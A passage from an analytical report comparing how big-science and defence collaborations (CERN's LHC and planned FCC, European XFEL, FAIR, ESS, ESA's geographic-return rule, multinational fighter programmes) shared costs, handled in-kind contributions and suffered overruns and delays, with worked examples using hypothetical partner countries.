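| Smaller items | about 80 |

Maiani, by then Director-General, said that only CHF 480 million of this was for items in the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18 per cent. CERN had planned to absorb the rest in its general budget.

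The managers blamed the lack of contingency and the 1996 cut, which one of CERN's research directors put at CHF 900 million. Some Council delegates held the managers responsible, including Hermann Schunck of Germany's research ministry, who complained that they had started new programmes despite the tight budget. The British delegate, Ian Halliday, asked why nobody had warned the Council earlier. Both sides had a point. The members had left CERN with no reserve, but that doesn't explain why they learned of the problem so late.

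The Council commissioned an external review under Robert Aymar, who was then running ITER. The reviewers held CERN's managers responsible but judged the LHC technically sound. According to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002), CERN had always left staff salaries out of its cost calculations, which can lead managers to choose wrongly between using their own staff and hiring a contractor. CERN agreed to count salaries and to regularly compare its spending with the work completed.

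The members had reacted badly to an early request for 4 per cent more, and they did not simply pay the difference. CERN moved the start to 2007 because of delays in industry, and stretched the payments to 2010. It also took out a bank loan, which it was still repaying in 2015. Managers reduced the use of two older accelerators, planned to switch them off for at least a year from 2005, and transferred some of the engineers who worked on them to the LHC. They also cut research on future accelerators to a minimum.

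Physicists who did not work on the LHC therefore bore much of the cost. Álvaro De Rújula, a theorist at CERN, warned that slashing both current research and development work "may be suicidal". ITER has no older machines to switch off, so it could not have recovered in the same way even if its members had paid in cash. A new laboratory would have the same problem.

### Breakdown, restart and final cost

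Protons first went round the LHC's ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later an electrical connection between two magnets failed, and escaping helium damaged a stretch of the machine. Strickland (2008) reported in *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped* that repairs would cost $21 million and last until about the end of June 2009. CERN restarted the LHC in November 2009. Schopper notes that it had to cover the cost from its constant budget.

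The LHC was about four years late against the 1996 plan. CERN gives the final cost of the machine and its experimental areas as CHF 3,756 million excluding staff, 44 per cent above the CHF 2.6 billion budget. That comparison ignores inflation, and the final figure includes research, injectors and test runs, so the overrun on the original scope was probably smaller. Staff cost another CHF 1,224 million, which would make the overrun look like 92 per cent if it were added to the final figure but not to the budget.

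The delay is longer if measured to full performance. The LHC ran at half its design energy when research began in 2010, reached 13 of the planned 14 teraelectronvolts in 2015, and has never quite reached 14. Physicists still used it to discover the Higgs boson, its most famous target, in 2012. ITER's costs have grown far more, and it has yet to produce any plasma.

### Why the detectors worked without binding contracts

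In-kind contributions have worked much better for the LHC's detectors, the building-sized instruments that record the collisions, than for ITER. CERN pays only 14 per cent of the materials budget for ATLAS and 20 per cent for CMS, the two largest detectors, according to a CERN guide reproduced in Cid Vidal's *LHC Cost*. Hundreds of universities and institutes around the world supplied most of the rest, often as parts they had built themselves. Their funding agencies signed memoranda of understanding, which were not legally binding, that set out who would provide what.

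Schopper traces this system to LEP, whose budget left almost nothing for experiments. Outside laboratories had to cover about 85 per cent of the €500 million cost of LEP's detectors, and most countries wanted to make their parts domestically.

A detector collaboration has no legal identity and no chief executive. The institutes' representatives sit on a board, which elects a spokesperson and decides by consensus. A committee of funding agencies oversees the finances, including a common fund that the partners pay into in cash. CERN decides whether to accept the experiment and appoints a technical coordinator to help keep the work to specification and on time.

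Schopper thinks this works because physicists know that their careers depend on the common experiment, and because basic research involves no military or industrial secrets. The institutes that build a detector also analyse its data, and all their physicists sign the resulting papers. An institute that delivers late therefore holds up its own research and annoys the colleagues it will work with for decades. Governments building frontier AI together would find it much harder to avoid secrecy.

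Schopper, who helped create the system, gives it too much credit for keeping to budgets and schedules. CERN's contribution to the detectors and the cost of the CMS cavern both rose, and the collider's delays probably gave the detector builders time they needed.

### Low bids, with a correction for poor returns

CERN normally buys supplies from the lowest bidder that meets its specification. It also tracks how much work each member country's firms win relative to what the country pays, and classes the country as well balanced or poorly balanced. If the lowest bid comes from a well-balanced country, a firm from a poorly balanced country can win the contract by matching the price, as long as its original bid was only slightly higher.

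In the telescope example, a firm in Aster offered to make the mirror for €270 million and a firm in Birch asked €300 million. Under CERN's rule, if Birch were poorly balanced, its firm could win the contract by matching the €270 million offer. The partners would then pay €30 million less than under strict geographic return, and Birch would still get the work.

CERN can also limit some tenders to firms from countries with especially poor returns. It treats a product as coming from the country where it was made or last substantially transformed, so a foreign manufacturer gains nothing by selling through a local office.

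Even so, the correction has not achieved balanced returns. For supply contracts between March 2026 and February 2027, CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes 18 of the 25 full members as poorly balanced, including Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest payers. France and Switzerland, the hosts, are well balanced. When contracts need the members' approval, a simple majority is enough and the 70 per cent test does not apply, so the largest payers cannot use the size of their contributions to direct a contract to their own countries.

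### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to build a much larger ring, the Future Circular Collider, in a 91-kilometre tunnel. The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with positrons and cost CHF 15 billion, according to *Europe physicists plan to build the next large, 91-kilometer particle collider* (2026). A more powerful proton collider could follow in the same tunnel, as the LHC followed LEP.

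CERN could not pay for the LHC's successor as it paid for the LHC, by making savings within a constant budget. The successor would cost about twelve years of the members' total contributions at the 2026 level. In October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* reported that CERN faced difficult negotiations over the money.

The Council has not yet approved the project and aims to decide by 2028. Its 2020 strategy for particle physics made an electron–positron collider the top priority after the LHC. Engineers published a feasibility study in March 2025, and in May 2026 the Council named the Future Circular Collider its preferred option. CERN (2026) announced that managers would look for a workable funding plan among members, non-members and the European Union, while France and Switzerland hold public consultations.

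Under CERN's current rules, a project approved outside the normal medium-term plan needs the votes of two thirds of all members (17 of 25), and those members must provide at least 70 per cent of contributions. Germany and one other large contributor could therefore block it.

Some of the wait has little to do with politics, because engineers needed years to study the tunnel and the LHC will run until 2041. But even if the Council keeps to its timetable, it will have taken eight years from setting the priority to decide whether to build, and CERN would not finish the new collider until the mid-2040s. The LHC took almost eleven years from its first planning workshop, in March 1984, to approval.

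## European XFEL, FAIR and the European Spallation Source: facilities built from members' parts

CERN's members pay mostly in cash, while ITER's supply mostly parts. Three newer European facilities combine the two methods, with very different results. The European XFEL, near Hamburg, is a laser that makes X-ray flashes short enough to film molecules as they react. FAIR, in Darmstadt, is a group of accelerators for studying heavy atomic nuclei and, in its full design, antimatter. The European Spallation Source (ESS), in Lund, Sweden, will fire protons at a tungsten wheel to release neutrons, which scientists use to examine materials.

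| Facility | Early cost estimate | Latest figure | Planned opening | Actual or expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European XFEL | €1,082 million (2005 prices) | €1,220 million (2005 prices) | 2015 | September 2017 |
| FAIR | €1.3 billion (price year unclear) | €3.3 billion (price year unclear) | about 2018 | 2028, as planned before a fire in 2026 |
| ESS | €1,843 million (2013 prices) | an estimated €550 million more | 2023 | end of 2027 or early 2028 |

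### The European XFEL

An early plan was to open the laser in 2012 for €908 million, including expected inflation, according to *Nine Countries Plan to Participate in the XFEL* by DESY, a German national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. By 2007 the estimate for a facility with ten experiment stations had reached €1,082 million in 2005 prices. To start building early, the partners committed money only for a smaller, €850 million first version. DESY (2007) announced that Germany would pay up to 75 per cent of that cost if the other countries could not cover more.

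The project cost €1.22 billion in 2005 prices, according to European XFEL's *Facts and Figures*. That is 13 per cent above the estimate for the full facility, but this comparison understates the overrun, because the partners seem to have built something closer to the first version. European XFEL's *In-kind contributions* lists control equipment for six instruments, not ten. The German Federal Foreign Office's text on the founding convention treats the €850 million estimate for the first version as construction cost alone. Adding €95 million for preparation and commissioning brings that estimate to about €945 million and the overrun to about 29 per cent.

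The laser produced its first X-rays in May 2017 and opened that September, according to Wikipedia's *European XFEL* article. It was two years behind the 2009 plan, and researchers have used it ever since.

In-kind contributions made up about half of the European XFEL's budget, but Germany supplied about €447 million of the €604 million total, almost entirely through DESY. Parts from all the other countries came to €157 million, or 13 per cent of the project's cost, so the arrangement was probably less risky than the overall proportion suggests. Russia, the second-largest contributor with 27 per cent, supplied only about €42 million in parts. If the accounts use the same prices for parts and cash, Russia provided nearly half of all the cash.

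### FAIR

FAIR also has a dominant host. It is being built next to GSI, a German laboratory that has run accelerators for decades. Germany agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the original cost and Russia about 17 per cent. Countries such as Sweden, Romania and Slovenia took much smaller shares.

heise online's *Particle accelerator FAIR* gives the original cost as €1.3 billion. In April 2026 FAIR's scientific head, Nilsson (2026), put the construction budget at €3.3 billion, about 150 per cent more. Inflation explains part of the increase, but the partners will also get less than they planned. FAIR stands for Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, yet the approved scope that Blaurock (2026), in *FAIR Project Status*, sets out does not include PANDA, the main antiproton experiment. It does include the central accelerator ring, which is 1,100 metres around, and the Super-FRS, a machine that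 sorts rare nuclei.

In July 2025 the members extended FAIR's founding convention by ten years and Poland confirmed an extra payment, according to GSI/FAIR's *Important decisions on the commissioning of the FAIR facility* (2025). That October, GSI/FAIR (2025) said it expected the first experiments in 2028 and that later stages would depend on the partners' approval.

Early in 2026 a short circuit started a fire in one of GSI's existing accelerators, which is meant to feed ions into the new ring, and managers had to postpone trial operation. CERN saved money by feeding the Large Hadron Collider from older machines, but the fire at FAIR shows that with this approach a fault in an older machine can delay the new one. In June 2026 Nilsson was still calling the approved programme "FAIR2028".

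### The European Spallation Source

Unlike the two German projects, ESS started on an empty site with no accelerator laboratory beside it. The *Statutes of the European Spallation Source ERIC* (2021) cap the construction cost at €1,843 million in January 2013 prices. Sweden pledged 35 per cent of that and Denmark, which hosts the data centre, 12.5 per cent. Germany pledged 11 per cent, the United Kingdom 10, France 8 and Italy 6, and seven smaller contributors pledged a total of 14 per cent. The pledges add up to about €65 million less than the cap, so the project had a funding gap even without cost overruns.

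Members' votes are proportional to their contributions, but any member can block an increase in the cap by voting against it. Even Estonia, which pledged €4.6 million, or 0.25 per cent, could do so.

The hosts pay in cash, while the other members were to provide about 70 per cent of their contributions in kind. *Procurement & In-Kind* (Weeks, 2018) put the target for parts and services at €685 million, or 37 per cent of construction. By the end of 2019 the expected total was €547 million, or about 30 per cent. Partners were still responsible for 70 per cent of the technical equipment, because much of the cash went on buildings.

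Global Construction Review's early report, *Europe's $2.2bn neutron microscope may be crippled by huge cost overruns*, put the overrun at €150 million and attributed it to the cost of materials and labour. In December 2021, ESS announced a two-year delay that it expected to cost €550 million. It blamed the pandemic and "technical challenges", according to Research Professional News' *Pandemic and "technical challenges" blamed for delay to construction of neutron source*. The €550 million equals 30 per cent of the original budget, but it may not all be construction cost, because the statutes provide a separate €810 million for early operations, including most of the cost of six later instruments.

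The ESS statutes scheduled the first neutrons for 2019. According to ESS (2026), managers expected in February 2026 to send protons into the target on 27 January 2027. ESS aims to welcome researchers by the end of 2027, according to its *On the Road to Science* (2026), but the science director gives the beginning of 2028 in LINXS's interview *Giovanna Fragneto*.

The facility will also have less power and fewer instruments at first than planned. The statutes specify a 5-megawatt accelerator and include 16 instruments in the construction budget. Managers now plan to complete the project with an accelerator capable of at least 2 megawatts, demonstrated at about half a megawatt, and six or seven instruments ready for users. They still intend to bring 15 instruments into use later.

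### How a part earns its credit

ESS prices each part before anyone makes it, using a Cost Book that lists packages of work and their values in 2013 prices. An institute that wants a package negotiates the details with ESS, a review committee examines the proposal, and the Council of member states approves it. The European XFEL used a similar procedure but let its managers approve contributions worth less than €1 million without going to their Council.

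The member receives credit for the part's Cost Book value, whatever the part actually costs, much as ITER's members do. The institute that makes the part bears any extra cost and any exchange-rate loss.

Under ESS's standard contract, the risk of damage passes to ESS when a part arrives in Lund, but ownership does not. *Agreed joint working practices* (Zambelli and Cosgrove, 2019) explains that ESS takes ownership and the member receives credit only after engineers have installed, tested and commissioned the part and the Council has approved it. Parts may sit in storage for years before that, and the manufacturer's warranty may expire in the meantime.

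In November 2025, a brief drop in the power supply at the European Spallation Source (ESS) damaged the moderator, which slows the neutrons to useful speeds. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, designs and builds the moderators as an in-kind contribution. Under the standard terms, ESS would bear the loss even if Jülich still owned the damaged part. ESS decided to wait for a second moderator that Jülich was already due to supply as a replacement. Its delivery, planned for 15 October 2026, determined when the whole machine could start.

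The Cost Book also left out two important expenses, one of which was value added tax. ESS's planners assumed that nobody would pay it because the organisation's legal form exempts its members, but the exemption does not cover the institutes that build the parts. In Sweden the tax could be 25 per cent of a part's value. By 2019 some institutes were delaying purchases or handing work back to ESS to avoid the risk of paying it, which left ESS's own installation teams with more to do.

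The other omission was the cost of managing the contributions. EU research grants paid for much of this work, including coordinators inside some partner institutes who could warn ESS of problems early. Zambelli and Cosgrove found that coordinators helped most when they worked inside a partner institute and dealt with one country. The grants could not pay for such a coordinator everywhere, and later funding was smaller.

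### A €10 million part that costs €14 million

Suppose three countries, Aster, Birch and Cedar, are building a telescope together. Cedar, which pays a fifth of the cost, supplies a cooling system that the partners value at €10 million. But its institute spends €14 million on the system and delivers it late, which delays installation by six months. Keeping staff and equipment waiting costs the central organisation €1 million a month, and the three countries share that cost in proportion to their contributions.

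The part and the delay together cost €10 million more than planned. The split depends on how the partners pay for the part:

| Extra cost paid by | Aster (50%) | Birch (30%) | Cedar (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar supplies the part in kind | €3.0 million | €1.8 million | €5.2 million |
| All three pay for the part in cash | €5.0 million | €3.0 million | €2.0 million |

Because Cedar contributes in kind, Aster and Birch do not pay for its €4 million manufacturing overrun, but they still pay €4.8 million for a delay they did not cause. The central accounts show a €6 million overrun and omit Cedar's extra €4 million, which appears only in its own books. Cedar does not receive its €10 million credit until the cooling system passes its tests.

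If those tests reveal a manufacturing fault, Cedar must repair it or go without the credit. If a power failure damages the system after delivery, the central organisation pays for the repair. It is therefore important to inspect parts when they arrive, because the two sides may otherwise disagree about when the damage happened.

The central organisation now needs €6 million that is not in its budget. If raising the budget takes a unanimous vote, Birch may refuse to pay for Cedar's mistake. The organisation must then either cut something else or ask Aster, as the host, for all €6 million. Aster may well agree, because it wants the jobs and has already paid for the buildings. But agreeing doubles Aster's own extra cost and shows the other members that the host will probably pay next time too.

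Like Birch with its late mirror, Cedar has little financial reason to pay for faster work, because its partners would get most of the benefit. A central organisation with a cash reserve could pay for that work itself, which could reduce the cost of the delay.

At the European XFEL, the largest contributors covered the gap. DESY's *The European XFEL GmbH* describes the 2009 plan, in which Germany's share was 54 per cent and Russia's 23 per cent. In the final account, their shares were 58 and 27 per cent. Together they paid roughly €200 million more than planned, although the total cost rose by only €138 million, because the other countries' combined share fell from about 23 to 15 per cent. At ESS, the host countries, Sweden and Denmark, were to provide about three quarters of all the cash, so they are the obvious ones to ask when cash runs short.

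### Why the X-ray laser did better than FAIR

A strong host laboratory, DESY, helped the European XFEL. The accelerator consists of about a hundred similar modules, each of which depended on work in several countries. Italy's nuclear physics institute, INFN, supplied half of the superconducting cavities that accelerate the electrons. A French laboratory at Orsay delivered the devices that feed power into the cavities, another at Saclay assembled the modules, and a Spanish laboratory contributed magnets. Polish staff tested every finished module in a hall at DESY.

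DESY took responsibility for making this chain work. Its own in-kind packages included writing procedures for the work at Saclay, supervising it, coordinating Russian magnet makers, planning the installation in the tunnel and commissioning the accelerator. Without this oversight, the chain could easily have failed as ITER's vacuum vessel did, with each country blaming another for parts that did not fit.

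ESS gave INFN and Saclay work similar to what they had done for the XFEL. INFN and a British laboratory each made some of the cavities, and Saclay assembled them. Zambelli and Cosgrove report that it was unclear when ownership should pass between these partners, and that ESS had to coordinate them. Given INFN and Saclay's experience, lack of skill probably does not explain the trouble. ESS was a new organisation without a laboratory like DESY behind it. Separately, it had to meet tougher safety requirements after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

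However, the difference in scope explains why FAIR did so much worse than the XFEL better than the choice of host laboratory does. FAIR's host, GSI, is also an experienced German laboratory, and Germany pays most of the bill for both projects. The XFEL is essentially one long accelerator feeding several instruments, and its builders could improve as they repeatedly made the same module. FAIR's full design combines several rings, the Super-FRS and four large research programmes, with many specialised magnets and buildings.

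Design maturity probably mattered too. DESY already ran a smaller laser, FLASH, that used the same superconducting technology, so its engineers had a working model for much of the XFEL. The XFEL's partners also reduced its scope before they started building, while FAIR's partners are still deciding when to build parts of the original plan. FAIR lost Russian contributions after 2022, but the XFEL had already received Russia's construction money by then. There are too few cases to separate these effects precisely, but FAIR's troubles suggest that a dominant host cannot make up for an overly ambitious design.

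### What in-kind managers recommend

The most detailed advice comes from ESS staff. *Build on Lessons Learnt on IK Contributions* (Zambelli, 2022) sets out twelve lessons, several about work that ESS should have finished before it signed contracts. A new facility should agree at the start how it will receive, test, accept and credit parts. It should also settle the tax position before governments fix their budgets, and plan early how partners' staff will get access to the site.

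Contracts should also specify each part precisely and include a procedure for changing the specification. ESS needed this because its partners were designing parts that had to fit together while other parts were still changing. Controlling how parts fit together from early on is cheaper than asking an institute to rebuild a finished part.

Zambelli also wants a central office for in-kind contributions with authority over more than contracts. The office should continually collect partners' real delivery dates, because an institute working on new technology may be unable to meet its contract date. A review in December 2018 found that late in-kind deliveries were contributing to schedule problems at ESS, and the next year ESS made its project director responsible for the supply of parts. A separate ESS (2022) review of lessons recommended that the in-kind committee report progress to the Council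 more actively.

Zambelli worked in the in-kind division, so he unsurprisingly wanted such an office to have more influence. Events at ESS largely support him, although a stronger office would not have prevented the pandemic or the power failure. His twelve lessons do not include a cash reserve, which seems a serious omission. An office that learns a part will be six months late can do little about it without money it can spend soon afterwards.

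## The European Space Agency: contracts in proportion to contributions

The European Space Agency (ESA) collects cash from 23 member states and spends much of it on contracts with their companies. Under a policy called geographic return, each country's companies receive work roughly in proportion to what the country pays. ESA's members therefore keep work at home, as ITER's do, but ESA signs the contracts and owns the finished satellites. It can pay a late supplier to work faster or withhold payment, which ITER's central managers can rarely do.

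### Compulsory and optional programmes

ESA's founding treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1981), requires every member to help pay for the agency's mandatory activities, mainly the science programme. Contributions depend on national income, and no country has to pay more than 25 per cent of the total. The members must agree unanimously on how much to provide over five years. ESA says these activities account for about 20 per cent of the money it receives from its members.

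Optional programmes bring in the other 80 per cent. They include rockets, Earth observation, telecommunications and the International Space Station. Any member can stay out of a programme, and the countries that join pay according to how much they want it. Italy, for example, provided 70 per cent of the money for Vega, a small rocket, and its companies won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*. A country outside a programme has no vote on matters that concern only that programme.

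Participants can also leave an optional programme if its cost, after allowing for inflation, rises more than 20 per cent above the agreed budget, but they must still pay their share of the spending already approved for the current phase. ITER's members have no such right to leave over cost. The threshold gives ESA's managers a good reason to keep overruns below 20 per cent, although they could also respond by setting a generous budget at the start.

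### The return coefficient

The Convention's rules on industrial policy, which the Japanese space agency reproduces as JAXA's *Annex V*, measure geographic return with a single ratio:

return coefficient = a country's share of the weighted value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions

Every quarter, ESA calculates each country's return coefficient, which is its share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. A country that pays 10 per cent of the contributions and wins 7 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.7. The ideal is 1. ESA formally reviews the coefficients every three years. The Council, where each member has one vote, sets the minimum for each period and may not set it below 0.8.

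"Weighted" means that ESA counts work for more or less depending on its technological interest. Suppose a country pays 10 per cent and gets 10 per cent of the contract money, all for routine work that ESA counts at half value. If everyone else's work counts in full, the country's weighted share is only 5.3 per cent and its coefficient is 0.53. The rule treats this as a shortfall because the country has received its full share of jobs but not of new skills.

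If a country is below the minimum at a formal review, the Director General must propose ways to correct this within a year, using ESA's normal contracting rules. ESA can, for instance, limit a competition to firms from certain countries. If the shortfall persists after that year, the Director General must propose measures that take precedence over the contracting rules, so a firm could receive a contract that it would not otherwise have won.

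The correction can be large. Suppose the country still pays 10 per cent, and ESA awards €3 billion of contracts in the three years before the review and €1 billion in the year after it, all at full weight.

| Position | Country's contracts (€m) | All contracts (€m) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the review | 210 | 3,000 | 0.70 |
| A year later, if it wins 7% of new work | 280 | 4,000 | 0.70 |
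| A year later, if it wins 11% of new work | 320 | 4,000 | 0.80 |
| A year later, if it wins 19% of new work | 400 | 4,000 | 1.00 |

ESA would have to award this country's firms another €40 million of work to reach the minimum, or €120 million to reach full balance. All of that work would come from firms in other countries that could otherwise have expected to win it.

In practice, members' return is between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. These figures cannot be the Convention's coefficient for every member, because shares of contracts and shares of contributions each add up to 100 per cent. If one country is below 1, another must be above it. The figures are probably either minimums or a simpler ratio of contracts received to money paid, which would be below 1 because ESA also has to pay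 its own staff.

### How the rule changes a bid

ESA calculates a return for each programme as well as an overall one, and says that extra work in one programme may not make up for a shortage in another. This makes the rule much harder to satisfy, because a country with plenty of satellite work can still demand its share of the work on a rocket.

Companies have to plan for this before they bid. Suppose three countries, Aster, Birch and Cedar, pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a satellite programme. A company in Aster that wants to lead a €100 million contract needs to place about €30 million of the work in Birch and €20 million in Cedar, even if its usual suppliers are in Aster. If only one firm in Cedar can make a suitable part, that firm can charge a high price because the bidder cannot easily go elsewhere.

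The lead company can't get round the rule by opening a small office in Cedar. ESA audits companies to decide which country their work belongs to, based on where they have their registered office, managers and researchers and where they will do the work. SatNews (2024) reports that the rule has frequently forced lead companies to choose subcontractors from a particular country, and that people often blame the rule for manufacturing delays.

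CERN's milder rule avoids much of this but leaves most of its members with a low share of contracts relative to their contributions. ESA's members would be unlikely to accept that in programmes they are free to leave.

### Why governments defend it

Space projects have high fixed costs, most of which come before anyone can use the satellite. *Moonshots and market failures*, by the economic consultancy Oxera, presents geographic return as a way for governments to pool money for such projects. Without it, a small country might reasonably suspect that its taxes would go to the established French, German and Italian manufacturers.

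Smaller and newer members also want to build their own industries. Eurospace, the manufacturers' trade association, wants ESA to buy faster but acknowledges the need to protect these countries' opportunities. Its paper *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* calls this a "delicate balance".

In November 2025, at a meeting of ministers in Bremen, ESA's members committed a record €22.3 billion, which ESA (2025) describes as 31 per cent more than in 2022, or 17 per cent after inflation. Geographic return was in place, but the increase is weak evidence for the rule because worries about European security had also made governments keener to spend on space.

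The rule increases what ESA can buy only if it raises contributions by a larger percentage than it raises prices. If it raised prices by 10 per cent, for example, governments would have to contribute over 10 per cent more because of it. Both effects are hard to measure. ESA rarely buys the same rocket or satellite both with and without the rule. Comparing the bids it receives doesn't show the effect on prices either, because companies have already chosen their suppliers to satisfy the rule, and nobody may have made a cheaper bid.

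### Ariane 6

Ariane 6, Europe's main heavy rocket, is the example critics cite most. ArianeGroup, the lead manufacturer, assembles the main stage in France and the upper stage in Germany, while a factory in Italy makes casings for the boosters. Firms in other countries supply smaller parts. In November 2023, ESA's ministers agreed in Seville to subsidise the rocket's operation. It first flew in July 2024, years behind schedule.

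Two months after the first flight, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the EU. Its short-term recommendations included ending geographic return to make manufacturing simpler and faster, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. The report argued that Europe's rocket programmes had "failed to react" to global changes in technology, and blamed complex decision-making, geographic return and the lack of a policy of preferring European rockets. European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge* quotes the passage. Those causes have different remedies, and the passage gives no estimate of how much each contributed.

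The delay itself is probably due more to the difficulty of building a rocket. Several private European companies have also struggled to develop smaller rockets, though they have some ESA support and do not have to spread the work across its members. Isar Aerospace's first rocket flew for 30 seconds in 2025, and the company called off another attempt in June 2026. Rocket Factory Augsburg had to take its first rocket apart on the launch site in July 2026 to investigate a fault. PLD Space was still preparing for its first orbital attempt that August. The British firm Orbex had already collapsed. These firms have less money and experience than ArianeGroup, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that choosing suppliers freely is not enough to get a new rocket into orbit on time.

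Geographic return is a more convincing explanation for Ariane 6's cost. A manufacturer would normally lower its price by merging factories and dropping expensive suppliers. If those suppliers are the reason a country joined the programme, its government will object. This also makes it difficult to speed up production. Ariane 6 made four flights in 2025 and four more by late August 2026, according to Kratos' *ESA Awards $634 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* (2026). The plan is to reach nine or ten a year from 2027, with the work still divided among the same countries.

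Weak competition also reduced the pressure to cut costs. The Convention requires ESA to prefer rockets from its own programmes for its missions unless they are at an unreasonable disadvantage in cost, reliability or suitability. ESA relied on the Ariane and Vega families for over four decades. If ESA had ended geographic return but continued to buy from the same manufacturers, they could have kept much of the saving as profit. The Seville ministers seem to have recognised this. In *Ministers back Europe’s sustainable and competitive space ambitions*, ESA says it will become an anchor customer for commercial services, partly to reduce the need for public money.

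ESPI, a European space policy think tank, accepted the Draghi report's account of Europe's decline but found its analysis of the root causes inadequate. It wanted more attention to satellite communications, which had sustained much of the industry until the late 2010s. CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) blames institutional, financial and industrial fragmentation, a much broader problem than ESA's rule for allocating contracts.

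### Galileo and the EU's money

The EU pays ESA to manage some EU projects, including the Galileo navigation satellites and parts of the Copernicus Earth observation programme. A separate agreement for each project determines which companies can take part. The EU has generally bought Galileo's satellites by competitive tender, in line with its single market rules. FlightGlobal reported that industry leaders had expected the EU to adopt geographic return when it was planning a joint space programme with ESA.

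The EU can do this because its members do not pay for Galileo separately. A government whose companies fail to win a Galileo contract still owes its contribution to the general EU budget. If the same companies failed to win contracts in an optional ESA programme, their government could refuse to join the next one. Abolishing geographic return, as Draghi proposed, would therefore be risky unless ESA's members also gave up much of their freedom to choose which programmes they pay for.

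The effect of competition is hard to isolate in Galileo, however. The programme was years late, partly because an early plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed before the EU took over the funding.

### Reform without abolition

ESA's members had begun looking for a compromise before Draghi's report. In June 2024 they agreed to try simpler purchasing on a few test projects. That December the Tiger Team, a group of officials and industry representatives, recommended keeping geographic return but applying it to fewer categories of work. It also suggested broader programmes, within which ESA could move contracts more easily. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's Director General, said there was no question of dropping the "very fundamental rule".

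Members were due to vote on a revised policy at the Bremen meeting in November 2025. ESA's announcement of the results mentions no change to the rule, and neither does its summary of the October 2026 Council (ESA, 2026).

ESA has experimented with a bolder principle it calls fair contribution. Companies compete for work and choose their own suppliers, and governments then adjust their payments to match the work their firms have won. Peter de Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reported in 2024 that some people in the industry doubted governments would accept this.

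The telescope example shows why they might not. Under fair contribution, Aster's firm wins the mirror contract with its cheaper bid, but Aster then has to pay the full €270 million for the mirror instead of its usual half share of €135 million. Birch no longer has to help pay for the mirror, but it loses the work. If Aster's finance ministry refuses to pay more, the partners either go without the mirror or return to bargaining over who makes it.

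### The European Launcher Challenge

ESA first tried the idea in the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new commercial rockets in which it acts mainly as a customer instead of controlling the design. Once a company reaches orbit, which it must do by the end of 2027, ESA will contribute to its operational flights until 2030. ESA also helps pay for upgraded rockets, which must fly by the end of 2028. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge* explains that private money must cover at least 40 per cent of an upgrade's cost.

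In July 2025 ESA shortlisted five companies for its European Launcher Challenge. It then asked their governments for money, expecting about €400 million in total, according to The Space Review. The governments committed €902 million in Bremen. European Spaceflight's *Updated* (2025) lists the pledges by country, and ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) gives the value of the contracts that followed.

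| Company | Home state | Pledged to it by all countries (€m) | Home state's part | Contract (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace | Germany | 205.7 | 86% | 197.8 |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg | Germany | 190.5 | 95% | 186.9 |
| MaiaSpace | France | 184.3 | 97% | delayed |
| PLD Space | Spain | 169.1 | over 99% | 158.9 |
| Orbex | United Kingdom | 34.9 | 62% | withdrew |

France and Spain gave everything to their own companies, and Germany gave 98 per cent to its two. These shares are much better evidence than the Bremen total that governments pay more when their own industry benefits. The new system therefore reproduces geographic return almost exactly, except that the companies can choose their own subcontractors.

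ESA held a competition to choose which companies could receive money, but the companies' own governments largely decided how much each would get. The governments set the amounts in November 2025, five months before the final proposals were due. The contracts ESA signed in August 2026 were worth between 94 and 98 per cent of what governments had pledged to each company. A company could not get much more money by submitting a better proposal unless a foreign government was willing to fund it.

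Géraldine Naja, ESA's head of space transportation, said in October 2026 that MaiaSpace's contract took longer because the company wanted all its support as payments for launches, while the other companies wanted help with development (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract*).

In Bremen, the United Kingdom had left €112 million of its pledge unassigned. Orbex, the only British company on the shortlist, went into administration in February 2026. In August, European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* (2026) reported that Britain had still not decided how to use most of its money. An agency with a common budget could have offered the €112 million to the remaining companies, but ESA had to wait for the British government to choose.

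## Multinational weapons programmes: Eurofighter, A400M, F-35 and the Franco-German fighter

European governments have developed combat aircraft together since the 1960s, and economists have looked for patterns in the results. The best-known rule of thumb, usually credited to the British defence economist Keith Hartley, is that a weapon's total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partner countries, and its development time with the cube root.

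If one country could develop a fighter alone for €10 billion in ten years, *n* equal partners would spend €10 billion × √n in total, or €10 billion ÷ √n each, and take 10 × ∛n years.

| Partners | Total cost (€bn) | Cost to each (€bn) | Development time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

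The first extra partner brings the largest saving per year of delay. It saves the original country €2.9 billion and adds 2.6 years, or about €1.1 billion saved per year. A fifth partner saves each of the other four only €0.5 billion and adds another 1.2 years, or about €0.4 billion per year. If the rule is right, a country in a hurry should keep the partnership small.

The rule covers development only. Partners should also save on production, because a larger combined order spreads the cost of tooling and gives workers more practice. They lose some of that saving if each insists on its own factory.

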